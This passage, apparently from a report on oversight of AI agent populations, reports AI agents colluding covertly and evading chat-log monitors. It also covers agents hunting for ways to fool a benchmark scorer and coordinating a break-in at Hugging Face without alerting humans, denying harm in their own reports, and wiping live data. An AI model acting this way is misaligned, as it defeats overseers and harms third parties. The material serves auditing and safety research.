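The count of 11 models out of 19 is weak support for Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models tend to collude without being told to. If the private channel made no difference, and each model's advantage was as likely to rise as to fall, it would still rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time. It would rise in 15 or more only about 1 per cent of the time, so the effect of the explicit instruction is much more convincing. Any rise could also come from better planning, because the two agents have an extra channel. In one of the published examples, the uninstructed pair are just agreeing not to do the same job twice. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of more communication.

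More usefully for auditors, the agents' messages did not reliably match their actions. Across the 19 models, the correlation between coalition advantage and the judge's score was slightly negative in both versions. Some agents planned collusion in their messages and then made ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call collusion on paper. Others gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. An auditor with only the chat log would clear these agents and accuse some of those that planned collusion but did not carry it out.

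Monitoring only the group's overall regret would not have been enough either. In the hospital task, one agent hands out shared resources. When that agent belonged to a coalition told to profit covertly, the coalition gained while overall regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed within the 0.04 to 0.09 range seen in honest groups. Coalitions of department agents, which had fewer choices to make, were less successful. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore start with the agents that control something the others need.

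Colluders could also hurt their own results. In the ticket task, some claimed authority over the others or offered to trade favours. In the worst cases, this raised the coalition's own regret to more than two and a half times its usual level, because its members all went for the same attractive ticket. Presenting bad options as helpful advice worked more reliably. Checking such claims against shared records reduced the effects of misinformation, and auditing the private channel also reduced collusion.

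All these measurements assume that the auditor already knows who is in the coalition. In a real population, the auditor would have to check every pair. If each innocent pair among 100 agents had a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious, the auditor would get nearly 250 false alarms. Most of the groups were also copies of one model making a single round of decisions with an agreed score. A market has no agreed score, because each firm wants something different, so the auditor would have to decide what counts as normal.

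### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

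The trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents given such tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within four hours they had a method that worked for every task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the findings. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

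Most of this was group behaviour, and an audit of one agent would have shown only part of it. One agent became a major coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with it, often through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents nearly out of budget and pressed them to volunteer.

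The agents also developed rules as they went along. They marked shared files with words such as HOLD and VETO, and often respected these marks. In one case, an agent announced a plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. A search found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, but none of them did. Auditors of human organisations often start from a tip-off, which they would not have received from these agents.

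The break-in also shows how names can mislead an auditor. The agents chose their own names, and the investigators at first mistook one for the title of a project. They were also unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent until they had enough records to trace messages to their writers. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages to guard against impersonation. They sent 429 signed messages in the period under study, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures can prove that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which person or company is responsible. Linking a key to that person or company would require the kind of identity binding that Chan and colleagues propose.

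### How the investigators worked

The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On the first visit, it received about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team asked how complete the records were, and OpenAI later checked and estimated that they covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. By the arithmetic above, a random 30 per cent of the agents would include both the writer and the reader of a given message only about 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI's selection was not random, so the true figure may differ, but the investigators still could not judge how sophisticated the cooperation was.

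For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every record that matched a simple search for use of the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action behind 93, identified a likely or certain author for six more, and could not trace the last one. With one miss in 100, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the share of untraceable messages is below about 4.7 per cent. The test takes little work, and any auditor could demand it before drawing conclusions from data that someone else supplied.

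There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, so the team used AI agents to search and summarise it. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data in a draft chart, another invented differences between two data sets, and one described a plainly malicious act without making that clear. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying but were not confident that they would have noticed it. The investigators also ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour, but had too little time to use much of the output on joint projects and team structures, where group-level evidence was most likely to be.

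Examining about five days of activity cost about $400,000 in model fees, which OpenAI covered with free credits. Excluding labour, that is around $333 for each of the 1,200 agents, or $571 for each one that joined the attack. At the same rate, monitoring one agent for a year would cost about $24,000. The cost could be far lower for agents that do less, since many of these records ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Sampling 30 per cent of the agents would cut the cost by 70 per cent but miss most pairs of agents.

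Even so, this case was easy in one respect, because a single company ran the agents and held nearly all the records. If the same 1,200 agents had belonged to a hundred firms, the investigators would have needed an agreement with each firm before they could trace messages across the whole board.

### Who checks the auditors

OpenAI was the subject of the investigation and set many of its terms. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used similar message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text.

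However, the team took no payment, and OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied more data when the first sets proved incomplete. Wijk and colleagues state in the published report that, except where noted, no additional redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. OpenAI (2026) also said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its account of what the models had done on both companies' networks. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were under pressure, because METR needs good relations with AI companies and a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

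This problem occurs in other cases too. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

Changing how auditors are paid might help, but paying them for each unsafe agent they expose can backfire. Suppose an auditor earns $1,000 for each one, and a thorough examination costs $300. If half of all agents are unsafe, a thorough examination earns $500 on average, $200 more than it costs. If owners respond by making their agents safer, until only one in ten is unsafe, the same examination earns $100 on average, $200 less than it costs. The auditor then starts to examine agents less thoroughly, and owners who notice can take less care over safety. Bova, Di Stefano and Han studied this problem in *Both Eyes Open* (2024), using a model in which successful strategies spread. They recommend that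 governments reward auditors by default and withhold the reward when evidence shows that an auditor missed something it should have caught.

That rule requires a way to find what auditors miss. Reports of later incidents would reveal some of it. A regulator could also plant agents with known faults and count how many the auditor finds. The instructed coalitions in *Colosseum* would suit this purpose because the experimenters know which agents are colluding. However, auditors might learn to recognise the planted cases, as models learn to recognise tests.

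For most agents on sale, outsiders have much less information than METR had. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Of its 240 entries on safety, 135 were blank because no public information existed. Only 227 of all 1,350 entries, which ranged from prices to technical design, were blank. There were published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents. These figures measure what outsiders can check, not how much testing takes place, because developers may have kept test results private, including those from third parties. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies offered substantive comments.

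Nearly all the agents also relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. An auditor who finds a flaw in one family may therefore have found it in hundreds of agents. That saves work, but it also means those agents could fail together. Most of the agents did not by default tell the people they dealt with that they were AI systems, so the operator of a marketplace may not know how many agents it has, in which case it can't draw a random sample of them.

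The law could require companies to publish basic facts and give investigators access. Before the results of the Hugging Face investigation came out, METR was already urging companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own findings, The Decoder reported. If a law only required a company to hire an auditor, the company could comply and still choose the dates, the questions and the redactions. A stronger law would specify who selects the auditor, how long companies must keep their agents' logs, and whether the auditor may publish without the company's approval. For populations with many owners, it would also have to let one auditor combine records from several companies, which the companies' confidentiality agreements might otherwise forbid.

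### Auditing and the five questions

The access an audit requires depends on what it examines. A marketplace can measure total orders from its own records, but examining exchanges between agents requires logs, and finding the cause of a problem usually requires access to the agents themselves. Competing firms may be more willing to accept an auditor than to lend an agent to a rival's simulation, provided the auditor doesn't share what it learns with the other firms.

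Detailed audits are slow. The report on the break-in appeared 44 days after the last events it covered. Measurements of the whole group can run continuously, and an alarm set at 10 per cent above normal would have gone off within a week or so of the rush job in the component market. Somebody would still have to work out what was wrong, and would have only a few seconds to do so if there were one trade per second. Agents that audit one another could react faster, but they have their own problems.

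Partial adoption works better for logs than for most safeguards, because an auditor can see a message in either party's log. If a random half of all firms share their logs, an auditor can see about 75 per cent of the messages between firms. If 80 per cent share, an auditor can see 96 per cent. However, firms with something to hide will be the last to join, and no other firm's log would record the messages they send each other.

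Auditors cannot check every possible coalition in a large population, so they have to choose where to look. They could start, for example, with the agents that control shared resources or with groups whose orders are correlated.

Agents and their owners can adapt once they know what auditors look for. A coalition can keep the group's total normal, as the quiet coalitions in the hospital task did, or stay just under the level that triggers an alarm. Auditors can respond by choosing agents and dates at random, without announcing them. This gives audits an advantage over simulated testing, because an agent in the real market cannot tell which of its working days auditors will later examine. If the agent behaves well every day because it assumes they will examine all of them, the audit has worked, unless the agent has only moved its dealings to a channel that nobody logs.

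## Reporting incidents and learning from them

Incident reporting begins after agents have caused harm (an incident) or could have but did not (a near miss), whereas an auditor has to decide where to look before knowing whether anything is wrong.

In the component market, a warehouse manager might be the first person to notice the over-ordering. By the sixth week after the rush job, the average firm has bought more than a week's supply it does not need. The manager cuts the next order by hand and complains to the agent's maker, which tests the agent in a steady market, finds nothing odd and files the complaint as a forecasting error. The other ninety-nine agents keep ordering as before. But if twenty managers sent such complaints to the same office, someone there could see that all twenty "forecasting errors" began in the same week, which no firm could see in its own records.

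### Noticing that something happened

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the exact date, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to notice and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A legal deadline normally starts when a company becomes aware of an event, so a deadline could have shortened only the time OpenAI took to tell the government, and noticing sooner would have required better monitoring.

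Owners cannot rely on their agents to report harm they cause. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents as tests and compared what the agents did with what they told the user at the end. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and agents running on GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

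The victim of an attack by someone else's agents may notice it first without knowing whose agents they are. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not say until five days later that its own models were behind the attack, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

### Who reports, and what counts

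*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and health care. It sets out seven choices the designer of a reporting system has to make. The last column applies these choices to the component market.

| Choice | Options | A version for the component market |
|---|---|---|
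| Goal | Learning, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or outsiders, to a regulator or another body | Any firm or employee, to an independent office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger got | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
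| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action | A notice to all hundred firms |

The goal of an incident reporting system limits the other design choices. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes, and people who expect a fine will keep quiet. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, and suggest that a government wanting both may have to build two separate systems.

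Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than disasters. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm. If a manager caught the excess orders in the third week and reported them as a near miss, the other firms would have six weeks' warning of the shortage.

Mandatory reporting systems mostly cover severe harm, and they can improve behaviour. In research that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. But companies look for gaps in these laws. Where the law exempted encrypted data, they did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13 per cent.

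Incidents involving populations of agents can go unreported when a threshold applies to each company's losses, because the harm may be spread across many companies. Suppose firms must report any loss above $1 million. If the runaway market costs each of a hundred firms $200,000, they lose $20 million in total, but none of them has to report it. A threshold on the combined loss would catch such incidents, but only if someone, perhaps the marketplace, can add up the losses.

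### What aviation reporting achieved

The usual model for voluntary reporting is the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots, runs it for the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use them to penalise anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the system's design.

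Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these features, and note that it has revealed hazards no other source had shown. Its two million reports show that people will describe their own mistakes if it is safe to do so, though they don't show how many crashes the system prevented.

NASA also runs a copy of this confidential system for close calls on the railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. An independent host is therefore not enough to make such a system work if companies see no benefit in taking part.

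AI companies may be no keener on reporting incidents than the railways. Wei and Heim point out that these companies compete hard and are reluctant to share technical details, which others may need in order to learn from an incident. Labour unions help run one of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Reporting is also harder when agents have many owners, because the person reporting may be describing a competitor's agent. Anonymity protects honest witnesses but also firms that invent complaints to damage rivals. Confidential reporting, in which only the receiving office knows who made the report, is a reasonable compromise.

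### When nobody owns the event

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance for this rule assumes that an incident involves one system failing once. The paper contrasts this with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and market prices collapsed within minutes. It also cites a cyberattack in which the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude, so that no single task was clearly reportable. It also criticises the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no organised way to report incidents.

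The component market shows how hard it can be to attribute such an event to anyone. A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Suppose one firm's agent had ignored the others and ordered exactly 100 units every week. Combined orders would still have passed 15,000, but in the tenth week instead of the ninth. The same is true for each of the hundred firms, so none of their agents caused the shortage if the test is what would have happened without that agent.

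This criticism applies more to the guidance than to the law. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system indirectly leads to, so a regulator could apply it to an agent that merely contributed to the harm. But a firm that sees only its own agent may not know that the agent contributed.

One answer is to have the event itself trigger the duty to report. The marketplace would report the shortage, and every firm with an agent there would then have to supply its records, whether or not it accepted any blame. Firms would be more willing to report if a report could not count as an admission of fault. The European Commission already takes this position in its reporting template for providers of the most capable models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

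### Duties in force and pending

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements and the gravest incidents | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
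| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 will probably have little to apply to before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In January, Fernández Ashman and colleagues still expected Article 73 to bind companies from August 2026. The dates for high-risk systems come from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, which still lists the guidance on Article 73 as a draft. The Article 73 deadlines come from *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers.

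Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters more for now. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. People and companies can now also report alleged breaches of the Act through a tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. However, the warehouse manager sees only that the shelves are full, and so doesn't know of any breach to report.

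California's law also creates a hotline for the public, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, so a ruined component market would not qualify.

All four duties fall mainly on developers of models or systems, not on the firms that run the agents. One advantage for populations is that a model's developer may see the same problem at dozens of firms that never talk to each other, since most widely used agents rely on three families of models.

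### Classifying reports and finding causes

Whoever receives an incident report has to check it first. Wang and colleagues collected 253 public reports of agent incidents and compared each with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 of them, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model, and found two that their sources contradicted. In one of these, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

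The way incidents are classified affects which remedies people look for. Nearly all the attacks that researchers demonstrated on finished products involved an adversary, but 62 of the 72 incidents in the catalogue that did harm in real use had no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a path that led to live data. Only 8 of the 199 incidents eligible for rebuilding were labelled "multi-agent". Such incidents may still be rare, or reporters may describe only the one agent they can see. Each incident could also have only one label, so a group failure during a company's own tests might be labelled as a testing incident instead.

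Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents turn an incident report into a test of whether the reported cause really produced the harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because the development work and the live site shared a database. ROGUE-AI recreated this as a small project in which running the software tests wipes 1,206 live records, and made a control version that differs only in using a temporary database. Agents on five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

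The effect of a hazard *H* is the difference between two probabilities of harm,

τ = Pr(harm | *H* present) − Pr(harm | *H* absent),

where the experimenter decides whether *H* is present. In the test based on the Medicare case, agents used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 30 control sessions. The estimated effect is therefore 93 percentage points.

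ROGUE-AI produced 108 such tests from 96 incidents, at $3.28 each. Agents repeated the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of incident sessions, depending on the model, compared with at most 1 per cent of control sessions. Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of the tests, counting any test with at least one harmful session. That figure includes 57 tests (53 per cent) in which current models did harm in the main runs, 23 that worked only with older or weaker models, and 16 that worked only after revisions, such as giving the agent more turns. The selection rule favoured well-documented incidents, so an ordinary news report would probably be harder to turn into a test.

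Twelve tests never reproduced the harm. Seven of them concerned deletions or cloud services, and their reports included the destructive command but little of the conversation and tool output that led to it. In the other five, no model took the reported step, sometimes because nothing in the task gave it a reason to. Eleven tests needed a product detail missing from the report, such as whether the program displays images in an agent's reply, and eight of these worked once the builders added it. A useful report would therefore include the model and its version, its standing instructions, the surrounding software, the earlier conversation and the last tool output before the harm.

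Wang and colleagues rebuilt the step before the break-in at Hugging Face, when agents began to use an unassigned message board. They could not rebuild the break-in itself, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. They ran 70 agents in separate containers and withheld a key that the agents needed from half of them. When a line in the settings listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. None of the 70 posted when the line listed a read-only service instead. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though the instructions forbade messaging other workers.

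Incident reporting works best when investigators can use a report to identify one hazard and remove it. In the component market, removing any one agent would change almost nothing. Investigators would have to think of hiding the average order from all the agents, and no single firm's report would lead them to that idea.

### From a cause to a remedy elsewhere

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that working controls in the software around the model would have fully prevented 40 incidents and partly mitigated 11. These controls set the model's permissions, isolate it from other systems and check its output. Only one incident seemed to stem mainly from the model's own goals.

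Ng and colleagues based these counterfactual judgements on public accounts and did not rerun any of the incidents. A missing safeguard is easy to name once the failure is known, and the survey serves as evidence in a paper that argues for such safeguards. They treat the figures as a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for every incident.

ROGUE-AI offers a partial check, because it also ran 62 of its tests with defences, mostly ones suggested by the reports or the vendors' fixes. With these defences, agents did harm in about 1 to 7 per cent of sessions, depending on the model. But some of the harm returned when the experimenters altered an attack to get around a defence. When the defence was a check on tool use, harm returned in 7 of 69 sessions for the least affected model and in 30 of 69 for the most affected.

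In a set of tests that agents failed 85 to 98 per cent of the time, repeating the rule in the user's message helped only a little, and agents still did harm in 67 to 80 per cent of sessions. Adding a note after every tool output to name both the hazard and its consequence worked better. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 session in 40, though other models still did harm in up to 62 per cent.

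A remedy then has to reach operators who were not involved in the incident. Wei and Heim find that public databases of AI incidents often lack the details needed for learning and have little support from industry. Reporting rules can also become fragmented. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A rebuilt incident is easier to pass on than a written warning, because any developer can run it on a new model. Running the whole ROGUE-AI collection costs between $0.54 and $47 per model.

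In a population of agents, a warning can do damage. If the reporting office warned the hundred firms to expect a shortage, every agent that read the warning would have a reason to order more. The office would have to explain the loop and ask firms to lower their multipliers, and at least 51 firms would have to comply.

### Why a count is not a rate

The catalogue behind ROGUE-AI contains 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, so the monthly count rose about 2.6 times. It is tempting to conclude that agents became more dangerous, but the number of reports is a product:

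reports = agents at work × incidents per agent × share of incidents reported.

The catalogue doesn't count agents, so it can't show whether incidents per agent rose or fell. Assuming the share of incidents reported stayed the same, incidents per agent fell by about half if five times as many agents were at work in 2026, but more than doubled if the number of agents did not change. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and Google's in 22, and Wang and colleagues think the difference probably reflects the size and openness of each company's user base.

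Dividing incidents by the number of agents may give a misleading rate when harm comes from encounters between two agents, because doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the possible pairs. A marketplace could instead publish incidents per million transactions. Auditors could estimate how many incidents go unreported by checking a random sample of transactions. If they found ten incidents and only two had been reported, the reporting system would be capturing roughly a fifth of incidents, though ten is too few for a precise estimate.

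### Incident reporting and the five questions

Anyone who sees the harm can describe it, so a first report needs little access. Finding the cause requires much more, including access to the conversation and tool outputs, which companies rarely publish.

Incident reporting takes effect only after an incident, unless someone reports a near miss in time to prevent one. Deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days are far too long to stop a runaway market among agents that trade every second, but a report can still prevent the next one.

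Voluntary reporting can work with few participants when an event affects many firms. If 20 firms are affected and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 88 per cent. But a single report looks like a forecasting error, and the chance of three or more is only 32 per cent. If an event affects only one firm, the chance of hearing about it is 10 per cent.

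Incident reports show which combinations of agents cause trouble in practice, so nobody has to test every pair or coalition. Reporting therefore takes less work than simulation as the number of agents grows, but someone has to be harmed before there is anything to report. The office receiving the reports also needs a way to recognise when a hundred differently worded complaints describe one event.

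Companies may avoid reporting by keeping losses below the threshold or by writing less down. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms worried about lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records. Publishing incidents is also risky, because agents that read how two orders of 140 avoided the supplier's check would learn to do the same. The receiving office could send the full account only to the supplier and the agents' makers until they have fixed the check.

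## Designing who can reach whom

Sending the full account of a trick only to the supplier and the agents' makers is a simple case of network design. This leaves the agents unchanged but may limit how far a mistake or an attack spreads from the first agent it affects.

### How something spreads, and when it dies out

False beliefs, bad habits and malicious instructions can all spread between agents in the same way. One agent sends a message, and another reads it, acts on it and passes it on. The empty file that seemed to prove a contact list had existed was one such message. A malicious instruction in a shared document might tell every agent that reads it to copy the text into other documents.

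Each step can fail. Suppose a recipient reads half of what arrives on a link, acts on a fifth of what it reads, and passes on half of what it acts on. The chance that the link produces another spreader is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. Epidemiologists call this chance the transmissibility, *T*. *Exact solutions of epidemic models on networks* defines it as the average total probability that a healthy individual catches a disease from an infected contact, which covers the whole time the contact is infectious.

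What decides the outcome is how many new agents each affected agent affects on average. If *k* is an agent's number of links and angle brackets mean an average over the population, that number is

*T*(⟨*k*²⟩ − ⟨*k*⟩) / ⟨*k*⟩.

If it is below 1, the message dies out. If it is above 1, the message can reach a large part of the population.

The formula contains the square of *k* because well-connected agents are both more likely to receive a message and able to pass it to more agents. An agent with 400 links is a hundred times as likely as one with 4 to be at the end of a randomly chosen link, and it can then pass the message along any of its other 399 links.

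If every agent has 4 links and *T* is 0.05, the formula gives 0.05 × (16 − 4) / 4 = 0.15. A message that starts with one agent then affects about 1.2 agents, including the first.

Now suppose that 990 agents have 4 links each and 10 hubs have 400 each, so that 1% of the agents hold about half of all link ends. The average number of links rises only to about 8, but the average square rises from 16 to about 1,616. The formula gives 0.05 × (1,616 − 8) / 8, or about 10.

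The figure of 10 is too high for a population of 1,000. The formula assumes a very large population with links joined at random, in which a hub would have about 200 links to other hubs. Here each hub has only nine other hubs to link to, so nearly all its links go to ordinary agents. An affected ordinary agent passes the message to 0.15 hubs on average, and an affected hub passes it to about 20 ordinary agents. When the few links between hubs are included, the number of newly affected agents grows by a factor of about 1.9 at each step, which is still well above 1.

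Even so, many outbreaks never spread past the first agent. If each link has a 5 per cent chance of transmission, an agent with four links affects no other agent 81 per cent of the time (0.95^4), so a tester learns little from seeing one outbreak die out.

*Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) notes that a threshold of this kind holds for networks whose links are uncorrelated and form no loops, but colleagues' agents often share many contacts. Hubs can also be worse than in the example. When link counts are unequal enough, the average of their squares grows without limit as the network grows, and even a tiny *T* is enough for an epidemic. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) calls such networks extremely vulnerable.

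Some evidence suggests that agent populations develop hubs. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly agents took part in discussions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with 1.6 million registered accounts. On a scale where 0 means perfect equality, Moltbook scored 0.86, compared with 0.37 for people at a conference. About two thirds of the active accounts showed signs of coordinated posting, but the score was still at least 0.78 without them. However, 93.5 per cent of Moltbook posts got no reply, so a hub's many links do not show that other agents act on its posts.

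### When agents follow the majority

The spreading formula treats each link separately, so a single message can affect an agent. Opinions and norms often spread differently, because an agent adopts them when many others already have.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of conformity in groups of 50 copies of one model, each holding one of two opinions. At every step, a randomly chosen agent sees the opinions of all the others and chooses which opinion to support. The agents have no memory of earlier steps, and their instructions don't reward agreement. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics ranging from gun control to cats versus dogs.

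Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. An even split gives 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own bias towards one opinion.

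When conformity is strong and bias is weak, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would normally reject, because each agent sees that nearly everyone else holds it. The study's phase diagram is a map of when this can happen, with β on one axis and *h* on the other. A group can get stuck if β is above 1 and

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2, the bias limit is about 0.27. An agent with a bias just below that would choose its preferred opinion about 74 per cent of the time if the others were evenly divided. At β = 4, the limit is about 0.54, so a group can get stuck on one opinion even when its members would choose the other 98 per cent of the time if the group were evenly divided. Testing such an agent alone, or in a balanced group, would not reveal the problem.

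More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in this region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the map on 20 random pairs per model, starting each group with 95 per cent of its agents on the disfavoured side. The predicted boundary separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the favoured one.

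They then added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and later removed them. In a group of 50 Gemma agents that normally settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the second position, and it stayed there after they left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Thirty-five is a lot to add to a group of 50, but the paper reports that fewer than 10 per cent was enough in some cases.

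The word "misaligned" in the title is too strong, since it means only that a group went against its own usual preference, whether or not that preference was good. The agents had no evidence to examine and no chance to argue. Every agent saw every other, so the study did not test network structure. It does suggest that a platform that displays opinions should count each principal once, because agents respond to the opinions they see rather than to how many agents actually hold them. If a few agents post ten times as often as the rest, they can look like a majority.

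### Attackers at the hubs

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) varied the network's structure in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Their agents play the naming game, in which two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. There is no reward for agreement across the whole population, but it usually settles on one word.

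Running a language model for every meeting would have cost too much with up to 100,000 agents, so the researchers used tables of how four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) respond to every possible memory. Earlier work found that such tables closely reproduce the live models' behaviour. The populations in this study played with eleven pairs of words.

Passaro and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could overturn an established word by replacing some of 10,000 agents with committed ones that always said the other word. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that flipped the population in at least half of the runs. The table shows the median share for two networks, an uneven one where agents had between 4 and 100 links and a more even one where most had 4 or 5.

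| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| The best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| The least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

An attacker who could choose positions in the uneven network would therefore need about 260 agents at the hubs, compared with 1,600 placed at random. The order of the three positions was the same in every condition, although their means (9, 21 and 37 per cent) were closer together. These committed agents only have to occupy good positions and repeat themselves, which requires no hacking skill or forbidden content.

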